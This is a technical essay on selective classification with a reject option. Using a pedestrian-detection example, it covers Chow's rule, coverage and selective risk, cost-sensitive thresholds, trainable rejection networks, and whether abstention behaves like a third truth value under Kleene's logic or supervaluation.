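# Selective classification and the reject option as a third truth value for perception

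## What it means for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets the program return no label. The idea goes back to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the newer name, "selective classification", and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the method to deep networks.

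Most of the interest in abstention comes from fields where a wrong label does damage, such as medical diagnosis and driving. In those fields the classifier is part of a larger system, and engineers write a specification for the whole system, which is a set of statements that must be true of its behaviour. Each statement is normally treated as either true or false. A classifier that can answer "yes", answer "no" or abstain has three outputs, so the specification could treat abstention as a third truth value between true and false. Whether that works depends on what abstention means, and it can mean several things, as a single example shows.

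### A person at the kerb

For each frame from a car's forward camera, a classifier returns "yes" or "no" to the sentence "a pedestrian is on the roadway ahead". The specification requires the car to stop whenever the sentence is true. Most frames are easy to classify because the lane is empty or someone is walking across it. Then a person appears with one foot on the kerb and the other on the asphalt. This frame is hard to classify because the sentence doesn't specify whether someone with only one foot on the roadway counts as being on it. A better camera would not help, since the light is good and both shoes are in full view.

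Defining a class does not remove its vagueness. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor sitting in a vehicle, which leaves open whether someone with one foot on the asphalt is "within" the road. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", treats finding an unambiguous one as an open issue, and adds that every non-mathematical definition has the same weakness. Formal logic does not solve the problem either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a formula defining "pedestrian" by legs, a torso, arms and a head needs definitions of those parts too, and nobody has a complete definition of a leg in terms of pixels.

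People who label training images face the same problem and handle it with labeling rules. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is widely used. Someone walking is a pedestrian and someone cycling is a rider, but a cyclist waiting at a red light is doing neither, so the rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. This creates new hard cases, because in many photographs the foot is out of sight. Another rule can cover those, but Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite list of rules will cover every case, and that a long list causes errors once annotators can no longer remember it.

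Under Oregon's *Senate Bill 424* (2011), a pedestrian is crossing the roadway in a crosswalk as soon as any part of the body, or a cane, crutch, wheelchair or bicycle, moves onto the roadway "with the intent to proceed". The physical threshold is exact, but the rule also depends on intention. A person who has stepped off the kerb to see whether the bus is coming is not crossing, but may look the same in a single camera frame as someone who is about to walk across.

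### Vague words and the space between true and false

A predicate is the part of a sentence that is true of some things and false of others, such as "is bald" or "is on the roadway". Philosophers call a predicate vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but for some people in between, neither our concept of baldness nor the way we use the word settles the answer. Borderline cases lead to the ancient paradox of the heap. Suppose moving a person one millimetre towards the road can never turn "not on the roadway" into "on the roadway". Then someone who starts at a shop door and advances a millimetre at a time will reach the middle of the lane without ever being on the roadway. This is absurd, so one of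 the steps must be at fault, but nobody can say which.

A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague word or phrase exact. "On the roadway" could mean that any part of the body is over the asphalt, that both feet are on it, or that most of the person's weight is. The person at the kerb is on the roadway under the "any part" reading but off it under the "both feet" reading. Oregon's rule is a legally binding precisification of the related phrase "is crossing".

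Classical logic gives every statement exactly one of two truth values, true or false. A third truth value is any further status that a logic assigns to a statement, and theorists disagree about what that status amounts to for borderline cases. Some accept intermediate values, even a continuum of them between 0 and 1. Varzi's main objection to the continuum is that it replaces vagueness with spurious precision, since we would have to decide whether Jones is bald to degree 0.6 or 0.59. Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine proposed in 1975, a statement is true if it is true under every way of making its vague terms precise, false if it is false under every way, and otherwise has no truth value. In a borderline case, "The person at the kerb is on the roadway" therefore has no truth value. "The person at the kerb is on the roadway or is not" is still true, because one half of it is true however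 the terms are made precise. Kleene's tables, which compute the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts, give that sentence the third value instead, so anyone who proposes a third value has to say which account they are using.

Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen defend the epistemic view, on which "on the roadway" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On this view, the sentence about the person at the kerb is either true or false, and the third status describes our ignorance of which. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, since no one ever drew such a line. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, concludes that vagueness in words is best described as a mixture of two uncertainties. A listener is usually unsure both of the facts, such as how tall Safia is, and of where the threshold for a word like "tall" lies.

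In camera images, too, either of Égré's two kinds of uncertainty can occur without the other. If a person is standing in the middle of the lane in thick fog, "A pedestrian is on the roadway ahead" is true under any precisification, but a careful classifier might still abstain because the fog obscures the picture. The person at the kerb in full daylight is a borderline case, but a classifier may return "no" with high confidence if it learned from annotators whose labelling guide told them to count every such case as "no". Whether a classifier abstains therefore does not establish whether the sentence has a truth value. Schwirten and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they trace disagreement among annotators to poor visibility in the image and to gaps between the definitions of neighbouring classes.

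### The pair (f, g), coverage and selective risk

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier that assigns a label to every input x, and g maps each input to 1 or 0. If g(x) = 1, the system accepts x and outputs the label f(x). If g(x) = 0, the system abstains, which Geifman and El-Yaniv write as "don't know". Abstention is also called rejection.

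In practice, g usually releases the label only if a confidence score is high enough. A common score is the largest number in the network's final layer, where the numbers are positive and sum to one, like probabilities. Chow's rule, which is the best policy under certain assumptions, applies the same kind of threshold to the largest true probability. The score can be useful without being a true probability, as long as it ranks the inputs f tends to get wrong below the ones it tends to get right.

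When the system abstains, f still produces a label, but g withholds it. That label does not affect the pair's score, so it can be arbitrary, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

Two numbers describe the performance of the pair. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts,

$$\phi(f,g) = E[g(x)],$$

where E stands for the average over all the inputs the system will meet. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs,

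$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)},$$

where y is the true label and ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad it is to release f(x) when the truth is y. With the simplest choice, 0/1 loss, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, and selective risk is just the share of accepted inputs with a wrong label.

Suppose the camera delivers 1,000 frames. The system releases a label for 800 of them, and 8 of those labels are wrong. Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is 8/800, or 1%. Dividing the 8 errors by all 1,000 frames instead gives 0.8%, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

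The 1% and the 0.8% measure different things and are close here only because coverage is high. The 1% is the conditional probability that a label is wrong given that the system has released it, which is what matters to whatever acts on the label. The 0.8% is the probability that a frame, picked before anyone knows whether the system will accept it, ends in a wrong label that nobody flags. This figure is useful for estimating how many such errors to expect in a month of driving.

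A stricter threshold can lower errors per frame seen while raising selective risk. If the system now accepts only 400 of the 1,000 frames and mislabels 6 of those 400, errors per frame seen drop from 0.8% to 0.6%, but selective risk rises from 1% to 1.5%. A supplier who quoted only the per-frame figure could report an improvement even though each released label was more likely to be wrong. A system that abstains on every frame has a per-frame error rate of zero, and its selective risk is undefined because its coverage, the denominator, is zero.

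Neither figure describes the 200 frames on which the first system abstained. They may show empty road, or they may all show a child in the lane. With 0/1 loss, the figures also don't distinguish between types of error, so eight false alarms give the same 1% as eight missed pedestrians.

### Inputs between classes and inputs unlike the training data

A system can abstain for two quite different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the two resulting kinds of abstention ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

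An ambiguous input lies in a region where the classifier cannot tell the labels apart. Sometimes the classes overlap there, so inputs that look the same carry different labels. The person at the kerb is an example if half the annotators wrote "yes" and half wrote "no". Sometimes the model is too simple for the true boundary, as when a straight line has to separate classes along a curve. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that more training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A classifier may therefore reject an input as ambiguous because the model is too simple, even when the word is not vague.

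An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data. The training set may have lacked people in carnival costume, the streets may have changed since engineers collected the data, the sensor may have broken, or an attacker may have built the image to mislead the model. The model is then extrapolating, so there is little reason to trust its label. The sentence about the pedestrian may still have a clear truth value. For example, it is true that a pedestrian is on the roadway when someone in a dinosaur suit is in the middle of the lane.

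The design of g determines which of the two grounds a system can detect. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a g that works separately from f and filters its inputs can compare them only with the training data, and is typically used only to detect novelty. Czarnecki and Salay mention one such filter, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably of an unfamiliar kind. Ambiguity rejection needs a g that uses the output of f, such as the threshold on the top score. That threshold detects novelty poorly when there are only two labels. The two scores sum to one, so the top score is always at least one half, and it can be close to one even for an image unlike any in training.

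A classifier can report the two grounds for abstaining, ambiguity and novelty, separately. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a method that returns a prediction set, which is a set of labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability. For a yes/no question, the set can hold one label, both or none. The classifier releases the label when there is exactly one. The paper treats a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, and gives each its own reject symbol.

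The symbols "ambiguous" and "novel" depend on the error rate the user chooses to tolerate as well as on the image. The method gives each label a score between 0 and 1 for how typical the image would be if that label were true, and keeps the labels whose score exceeds the tolerated error rate. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no". At a tolerated error rate of 1%, the method keeps both labels and outputs "ambiguous". At 5%, it keeps only "yes" and outputs that. At 35%, it keeps neither and outputs "novel". The two symbols carry more information than a single "reject", but they do not identify what is wrong with the image.

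### The planner, the fallback and three questions

Czarnecki and Salay divide an automated driving system into perception, which includes the classifier, planning, which chooses actions based on perception's output, and control, which turns those choices into steering and braking. When the system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a driving network that detects a situation it cannot handle, disengages in advance and alerts the human driver. In a clinic, the natural fallback is to pass the case to a specialist, who may have an hour to review it. A car has far less time, because at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second.

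A single "reject" output omits the reason for abstaining, which the planner needs to choose a response. If the classifier abstained because a person is standing half on the kerb, it is sensible to slow down and look again, since the person will probably step forward or back within a second or two. If water has got into the camera, the next frame will be no better, and the car will only travel further while it waits for a clearer view. Both cases produce the same output, so unless perception sends more information, the planner has to choose one response that is safe in either case, and such a response may not exist.

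This raises three questions. Is abstention a truth value that we can use in a specification and reason with as we do with true and false, or is it only a fact about the classifier? Can a tester check a requirement such as "selective risk below 1%" from a sample, when selective risk is an average over all the inputs the system will ever meet? What must the planner or the fallback do after an abstention, when the person may already be on the roadway?

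## When withholding a label is the best decision

It is better to withhold a label when a wrong one is too likely or would do too much harm. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, made this a mathematical rule in 1957 for machines that read the numbers on cheques. In 1970, by then at IBM, he worked out how many rejections it takes to avoid one error. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

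### Reading cheques

The machines in Chow's 1957 paper read digits and symbols in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and a circuit compared that signal with the ones that perfectly printed characters would produce. Worn print and electrical noise distorted the signals, so some could have come from more than one character. Chow gave the machine an extra output, rejection, and asked which signals it should reject.

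Chow starts by assigning a loss to every combination of true character and decision. Misreading a character must have a greater loss than rejecting it, and rejecting it a greater loss than reading it correctly, but otherwise the losses can differ. In his example, misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a 9. For each signal, the best machine computes the expected loss of every possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one minimizes the expected loss for each signal.

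Chow also described a machine that never errs because it accepts a signal only if exactly one character could have produced it. This works only when the noise has an outer limit. If the noise follows a bell curve, which has no outer limit, any signal could have come from any character, so the machine rejects everything.

### Chow's rule

The rule becomes very simple when all errors cost the same. Let a correct label cost 0, a wrong label 1 and a rejection d. The posterior is the probability of each label given the input, and m(x) is the largest posterior for input x. If the classifier releases the likeliest label, it is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so the expected cost of releasing the label is also 1 − m(x). Rejecting costs d whatever the truth is. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − m(x) is greater than d, which is the same as

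$$m(x) < 1-d.$$

At d = 0.1, for example, the classifier abstains unless some label has a probability of at least 90%. With two labels, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if d is below 1/2. With n labels, the limit is 1 − 1/n.

The rule rejects more often when the classes overlap more. In his 1970 paper, Chow works through two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. The rule rejects any measurement within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two averages. At d = 0.1, his formulas give a rejection rate of 52% if the averages are two standard deviations apart and 7% if they are four apart. A sharper sensor can therefore eliminate most rejections without changing what the labels mean.

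### How many rejections it takes to avoid an error

Chow wrote R for the rejection rate, which is one minus coverage, and E for the error rate over all inputs, unlike selective risk, which is the error rate over accepted inputs only. R and E both depend on the threshold t, because the classifier rejects x when m(x) is below 1 − t. The best t equals the rejection cost d.

Suppose the designer lowers t very slightly. The inputs that the classifier now rejects, and previously accepted, all have a largest posterior of almost exactly 1 − t. A share t of them would have been errors. Rejecting a few more inputs thus removes t errors per extra rejection, or

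$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

We can check Chow's relation on a simple case. Let p be the probability of "yes", and suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all inputs. The classifier rejects when p is between t and 1 − t, so the rejection rate is R = 1 − 2t. It errs with probability p when it answers "no" and 1 − p when it answers "yes". Adding these up over the accepted inputs gives t²/2 from each side, so the error rate is E = t². The derivatives of E and R with respect to t are 2t and −2, and their ratio is −t, which matches Chow's relation. Coverage is 2t, so selective risk is t²/(2t), or t/2.

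| Threshold t | Rejection rate | Errors per input seen | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Removing the first errors takes few rejections. Near t = 0.5, two extra rejections avoid one error. Near t = 0.01, avoiding one error takes a hundred extra rejections, and 99 of the withheld labels would have been correct. Chow noted that this matched practical experience, in which removing the last errors took excessive rejection.

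The rule's rejection rate also has an upper limit. If the classifier had to answer, it would err on each rejected input with probability at least t. Hellman and Raviv (1970) used this in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* to show that the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejection, divided by t. At t = 0.1, a classifier that errs on 2% of inputs when it must answer will reject at most 20% of inputs.

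Hellman and Raviv also showed that the rejection rate falls exponentially as independent observations of the same object accumulate. In the bell-curve example, averaging four independent measurements doubles the separation between the classes, which cuts rejections from 52% to 7%. This is a good reason to look again after an abstention, but successive camera frames are rarely independent. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same fog, and if a person stands still with one foot on the kerb, later frames mostly repeat the first.

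### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Some errors on the road are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a pedestrian, 1 to a false alarm that makes the car brake for nothing, 0.5 to an abstention that makes the car slow down, and 0 to a correct label. Given a probability p that a pedestrian is on the roadway, Chow's general rule from 1957 compares the expected losses of reporting a pedestrian, reporting a clear road, and abstaining.

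| Decision | Expected cost | p = 0.002 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 100p | 0.2 | 10 | 60 |
| "Yes" | 1 − p | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To minimize expected loss, the classifier should answer "no" when p, the probability of "yes", is below 0.005, answer "yes" when p is above 0.5, and abstain in between. It therefore has to be more than 99.5% sure to answer "no", but only more than 50% sure to answer "yes". A single threshold on the top score can't reproduce this rule, because the top score is 0.9 both at p = 0.1, where the classifier should abstain, and at p = 0.9, where it should answer "yes".

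Unequal costs therefore need two thresholds. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a common way to find them from the classifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of pedestrians it detects against the share of empty scenes that set off a false alarm. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, and the designer picks the pair with the lowest total cost. One variant limits the rejection rate of each class separately. This is useful for a car because a classifier that rejects 5% of all frames could still reject most of the frames with a pedestrian in them.

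Changing the costs moves the abstention band, even if the camera, the network and the meaning of "pedestrian" stay the same. If abstaining cost 0.1 instead of 0.5, the band would run from 0.001 to 0.9. If it cost 1, the classifier would never abstain, because a "yes" never costs more than that. If abstaining still cost 0.5 but worn brakes raised the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 2, the classifier would abstain on a frame with p = 0.6 instead of answering "yes".

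This makes it awkward to use abstention as a third truth value. Whether a person with one foot on the kerb is a borderline case of "on the roadway" does not depend on the price of brake pads. The abstention band also fails to pick out the borderline cases. At these costs the classifier abstains at p = 0.02 but answers "yes" at p = 0.6, even if that 0.6 reflects a split among annotators over the person at the kerb. An engineer could fix the extent of the middle verdict by writing the costs into the specification, but the verdict would then mean "too risky to answer at these costs", and the vagueness of "on the roadway" would affect it only through p.

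### Three ways to set the threshold

Designers often cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, for instance when errors cause injuries and abstentions cause delays of minutes. Franc and colleagues compare three formulations of the problem, two of which do not require a penalty for abstention. In the cost-based model, which is Chow's, the designer sets a penalty for abstaining and minimises the average penalty. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the selective classifier with the highest coverage. In the bounded-coverage model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest selective risk.

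Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of selective classifier solves all three formulations. Its f is the Bayes classifier, which chooses the label with the lowest expected loss for each input. Its g accepts an input if the conditional risk, meaning the expected loss of that label on that input, is below a threshold. Intuitively, whatever the coverage, the classifier should accept the least risky inputs first. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold.

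In the evenly spread example, an abstention cost of 0.1, a maximum selective risk of 5% and a minimum coverage of 20% all give the threshold t = 0.1. A designer who sets the 5% limit is therefore implicitly treating an abstention as one tenth as bad as an error.

A limit on selective risk is much weaker than a limit on the risk of each label. With the same numbers and a selective risk of 5%, the classifier still accepts inputs on which its label has almost a 10% chance of being wrong, because safer inputs lower the average. Likewise, requiring selective risk below 1% permits some labels that are far less than 99% reliable. If these labels cluster in a particular situation, such as dusk, the car can meet the requirement overall while performing badly every evening.

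When many inputs have exactly the same conditional risk, the best g may have to choose among them at random. Chow's 1970 paper gives an example in which three-eighths of the inputs fall where two classes overlap, and each of these has a one-in-three chance of error. Accepting them all gives 12.5% errors and no rejections, while rejecting them all gives no errors and 37.5% rejections. Reaching a coverage of exactly 80% means accepting 7 in 15 of them at random. Two identical frames could then get different verdicts, which is acceptable for a decision rule but very strange for a truth value. The cost-based model always has a best rule that doesn't use randomness. The other two models also have one if almost no inputs have a conditional risk exactly at the threshold.

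### When the probabilities are only estimates

All of this assumes that the designer knows the true posteriors, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold the posterior lies on. At a rejection cost of 0.2, for example, "yes" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

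This helps less when a threshold is extreme. In the pedestrian example, the right decision depends on whether p is above or below 0.005. If the network outputs 0.004 and the true value is 0.02, the classifier answers "no" with an expected loss of 2, four times the loss from abstaining. An error of 0.016 would hardly matter in the middle of the scale.

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain estimation errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Suppose that, at 90% confidence, a network's "yes" labels are right only 80% of the time and its "no" labels are right 95% of the time. A single threshold of 90% would then accept "yes" labels that are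 too risky and withhold some "no" labels that are safe enough. Raising the threshold for "yes" and lowering it for "no" corrects both mistakes. Separate thresholds cannot correct an error that varies within a class, such as when a network is overconfident about pedestrians only at night.

Others asked how much worse a rule learned from data can perform than the best possible one. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces this work to Herbei and Wegkamp, who in 2005 proved upper bounds on that gap for classifiers with a reject option and a fixed rejection cost. In 2008, Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed a training loss that accounts for the rejection cost.

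Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri raised a more basic objection in 2016. According to Mao, they argued that a threshold on the classifier's own confidence is generally not the best rejection rule unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier, and that in most cases no threshold is adequate. For example, a simple classifier might detect people by looking for upright shapes, with more confidence the taller the shape. Its worst mistakes would be lamp posts, and because they are so tall, raising the threshold would reject children first and lamp posts last. Cortes and colleagues therefore proposed learning the classifier f and the rejection rule g together, but from different families of functions, so that g can identify lamp posts even if f cannot.

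Franc and colleagues find that a threshold is always enough, even for a fixed f that is not the Bayes classifier. This is compatible with the criticism by Cortes and colleagues because the two results concern thresholds on different quantities. Franc and colleagues threshold the true conditional risk of f, which is high for lamp posts, whereas Cortes and colleagues criticise a threshold on the confidence that f reports, which is also high for lamp posts. Franc and colleagues propose learning a separate score that ranks inputs by their conditional risk, for example by training a second model to predict the loss of the first. Both groups thus learn something about the input that the classifier's confidence leaves out.

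The more recent *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) separates two reasons for rejecting an input. It restates the best rule for a given network under cross-entropy, the loss that most classification networks minimise in training. The expected cross-entropy on an input is the entropy of the true posterior, which is large when the labels are evenly balanced, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. The best rule rejects when the divergence exceeds a limit, which is lower for inputs with higher entropy. A network should therefore abstain when the input is ambiguous or when its own probabilities are wrong. It can estimate the ambiguity from its output, but the error in its probabilities depends on the true posterior, which it does not have.

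### Training a network to reject

By 2019, researchers were building rejection into the training of deep networks. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known designs, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers.

SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head supplies the label, and the selection head gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether to release it. Training minimises the selective risk on the training data plus a penalty for missing a target coverage, so SelectiveNet is a trainable version of the bounded-coverage model. With this objective alone, the body could fail to learn from inputs that the selection head rejects, so an auxiliary head learns to label every input during training and is dropped afterwards.

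Deep Gamblers adds one more label to the list, for abstention, and treats the network's output as a gambler's division of money. The network bets a share of its money on each label and keeps the rest in reserve. If the true label is y, the training objective rewards it with

$$\log\left(o\,b_y + b_0\right),$$

where b_y is the bet on y, b₀ is the reserve and o is the payout per unit bet. With known posteriors, a little calculus shows that keeping all the money in reserve is best exactly when no label has a probability above 1/o. That is Chow's rule with 1 − d = 1/o. A payout of 1.25, for example, corresponds to a threshold of 80% and a rejection cost of 0.2.

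Both designs still depend on good estimates. Mishra and colleagues trace a weakness of SelectiveNet to its training signal. The selection head learns which inputs are hard from the loss on the training data, but a large network can label almost all of that data correctly, which leaves the loss close to zero everywhere and gives the head little to learn from. An earlier remedy discarded the selection head after training and put a threshold on the top score instead. Mishra and colleagues keep the head and add a loss term that pulls the head's score towards the top score, and they report better results than both older designs on image datasets. However, the added term still relies on the network's own confidence, so a lamp post that the network confidently labels a pedestrian would push the selection score in the wrong direction.

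Some of the practice now also has theoretical support. The loss that Chow's rule minimises jumps between fixed values, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly and has to use a smooth substitute. The best network for the substitute may do poorly on the real loss. Finding a substitute that avoids this problem was an open question for classifiers with many labels and a separately learned g. Mao answers it with several families of substitutes and proves bounds that apply to finite data and to the particular family of functions being trained. Some of the substitutes work in two stages, so a designer can train an ordinary classifier first and learn when to reject afterwards. The bounds are relative to the best f and g in the chosen family, so a network can satisfy them and still handle lamp posts badly if every pair in the family does.

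### An error rate without any labels

A derivation such as Chow's identifies the best rule for given probabilities and costs. It can't establish that a particular network has the probabilities right, and one of Chow's own suggestions shows how much depends on this. His relation between errors and rejections can be added up over all thresholds from 0 to t:

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s).$$

The right-hand side contains only rejection rates. A designer can therefore run the classifier on unlabelled inputs, count how many it rejects at each threshold and calculate the error rate without identifying any errors. Chow recommended this because finding errors by hand was slow and expensive.

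If a network gives its top label a probability of 99% on every frame, it rejects nothing at thresholds above 0.01 and everything at thresholds below that. The formula gives an error rate of 1%, even if the network gets a third of its labels wrong, because the formula uses only the network's own probabilities. Chow also proposed plotting the calculated curve against a measured one to test the assumed probabilities. The gap would be obvious for this network, but the measured curve requires frames that someone has labelled.

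## Whether abstention follows the rules of a third truth value

Even if a network's probabilities are all correct, so that every abstention is the best decision available, a specification needs more. Its requirements are compound sentences, such as "if a pedestrian or a cyclist is on the roadway ahead, the car is braking". When each part of such a sentence is true or false, those values determine whether the whole is true. To serve as a third truth value, abstention would have to follow rules that also determine the value of the whole from the values of its parts.

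### Kleene's tables

Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic places a third value, "unknown", between false and true. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. The table shows "and" and "or", where the order of A and B doesn't matter.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
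| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, derive these rules by ordering the values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. An unknown part could turn out either true or false, so the whole is definite only if both possibilities give the same result. For example, "unknown and false" is false because one false part makes the whole false.

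In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) sets two conditions for a three-valued truth table. It must agree with classical logic when every part of a sentence is definite, and a definite result must not change when indefinite parts become definite. Kleene's strong tables meet both conditions, but so do tables on which one indefinite part makes the whole sentence indefinite. On those tables, "a pedestrian or a plastic bag is ahead" would be indefinite whenever the bag was unclear, even with the pedestrian in plain view.

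### A blob between pink and red

Fine nevertheless rejects Kleene's tables for vague words. In his example, a blob is on the border between pink and red, so "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both. "The blob is pink and pink" only repeats "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", yet one is false and the other indefinite, and a table has only one entry for that combination. The table for "or" fails in the same way, since "the blob is pink or red" is true and "the blob is pink or pink" is indefinite. Fine extends the argument to tables with more truth values, including degrees of truth, provided that two indefinite parts joined by "and" must give an indefinite whole.

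Supervaluation gives the correct results for the blob because it makes all the words precise together. Each precisification has one boundary between pink and red, and the blob falls on one side of it. "Pink or red" is therefore true on every precisification and "pink and red" on none, while "pink" is true on some and false on others. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", it is both pink and small on some precisifications but not on others, so "pink and small" has no truth value.

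On this account every law of classical logic still holds, but an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is. Critics argue that if "Herbert is bald or he is not" is true, one half must be true, so Herbert is not a borderline case. Fine grants that the argument has force, but thinks it confuses truth on one precisification with truth on all of them. He compares the case to an ambiguous word. If John went fishing, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half is true on both. Fine also allows that the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") could fail if the vagueness belonged to the thing described and not to the words, as it might for a vague visual experience.

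Fine later proposed instead that vagueness concerns how a word relates to a whole range of cases, not just to one. If so, an abstention on a single frame is poor evidence of vagueness, whatever logic it follows.

### Testing a threshold on compound claims

To compare a classifier with these logics, we need an abstention rule for sentences as well as labels. Suppose the system marks a sentence true if its probability is at least 0.9, marks it false if its probability is at most 0.1, and otherwise abstains. Suppose also that a frame shows someone standing astride a bicycle. The labels are mutually exclusive, with posterior probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.50 for cyclist and 0.02 for neither.

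| Sentence | Probability | Verdict at threshold 0.9 | Kleene's table applied to the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.48 | withheld | unknown |
| Cyclist | 0.50 | withheld | unknown |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.98 | true | unknown |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0 | false | unknown |
| Pedestrian or pedestrian | 0.48 | withheld | unknown |

As in Fine's blob example, two withheld claims joined by "or" give "true" in one row and "withheld" in another, so no truth table can reproduce the verdicts. This matters when the car must brake for both pedestrians and cyclists. "Pedestrian or cyclist" is then enough for the planner, but combining the separate verdicts by Kleene's table would discard that answer even though it is 98% certain.

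So far a threshold behaves like supervaluation, but it treats conjunction differently. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, and "the left lane is clear" and "the right lane is clear" are independent and each have a probability of exactly 0.95, the system releases both claims but withholds their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. At a threshold of 0.9 the system would release this conjunction, but it would withhold the conjunction of three such claims, which has a probability of about 0.857. Classical logic, Kleene's tables and supervaluation all make "A and B" true when A and B are both true. A threshold on probability therefore violates even the condition that definite parts combine classically.

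Even when each claim is well above the threshold, the conjunction of many claims can fall below it. Six independent claims at 99% each have a conjunction at about 94%, which a 95% threshold withholds. If the claims are not independent, their separate probabilities don't determine the probability of their conjunction. Two claims at 95% each have a conjunction at 90% if they never fail together and at 95% if they always do, and a 95% threshold releases it only in the second case.

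A system therefore cannot compute the verdict on a compound from the verdicts on its parts. It can apply the threshold to the compound's probability instead, but calculating that requires joint probabilities, which two separate detectors do not supply.

### What a prediction set changes

A system that reports a prediction set can use a different rule. It releases a sentence as true if the sentence holds for every member of the set, releases it as false if it holds for none, and otherwise leaves it open. For the person astride the bicycle, pedestrian and cyclist together have a probability of 0.98, so they form a 95% set. The system leaves "pedestrian" and "cyclist" open, releases "pedestrian or cyclist" as true and releases "pedestrian and cyclist" as false. If the system releases two sentences as true, it also releases their conjunction as true, because both hold for every member of the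 set.

In the two-lane example, the set achieves this by releasing fewer claims. Both lanes are clear with probability 0.9025, only the left is blocked with probability 0.0475, only the right is blocked with the same probability, and both are blocked with probability 0.0025. "Both clear" falls short of 95%, so a 95% set must also include a state with a blocked lane, and the system can release at most one of the two claims that the threshold released. At 90%, "both clear" is enough, and the system releases both claims and their conjunction. Whenever the set contains the true state, all the released claims are true together, whereas a 95% threshold only guarantees that each claim taken separately has a probability of at least 95%.

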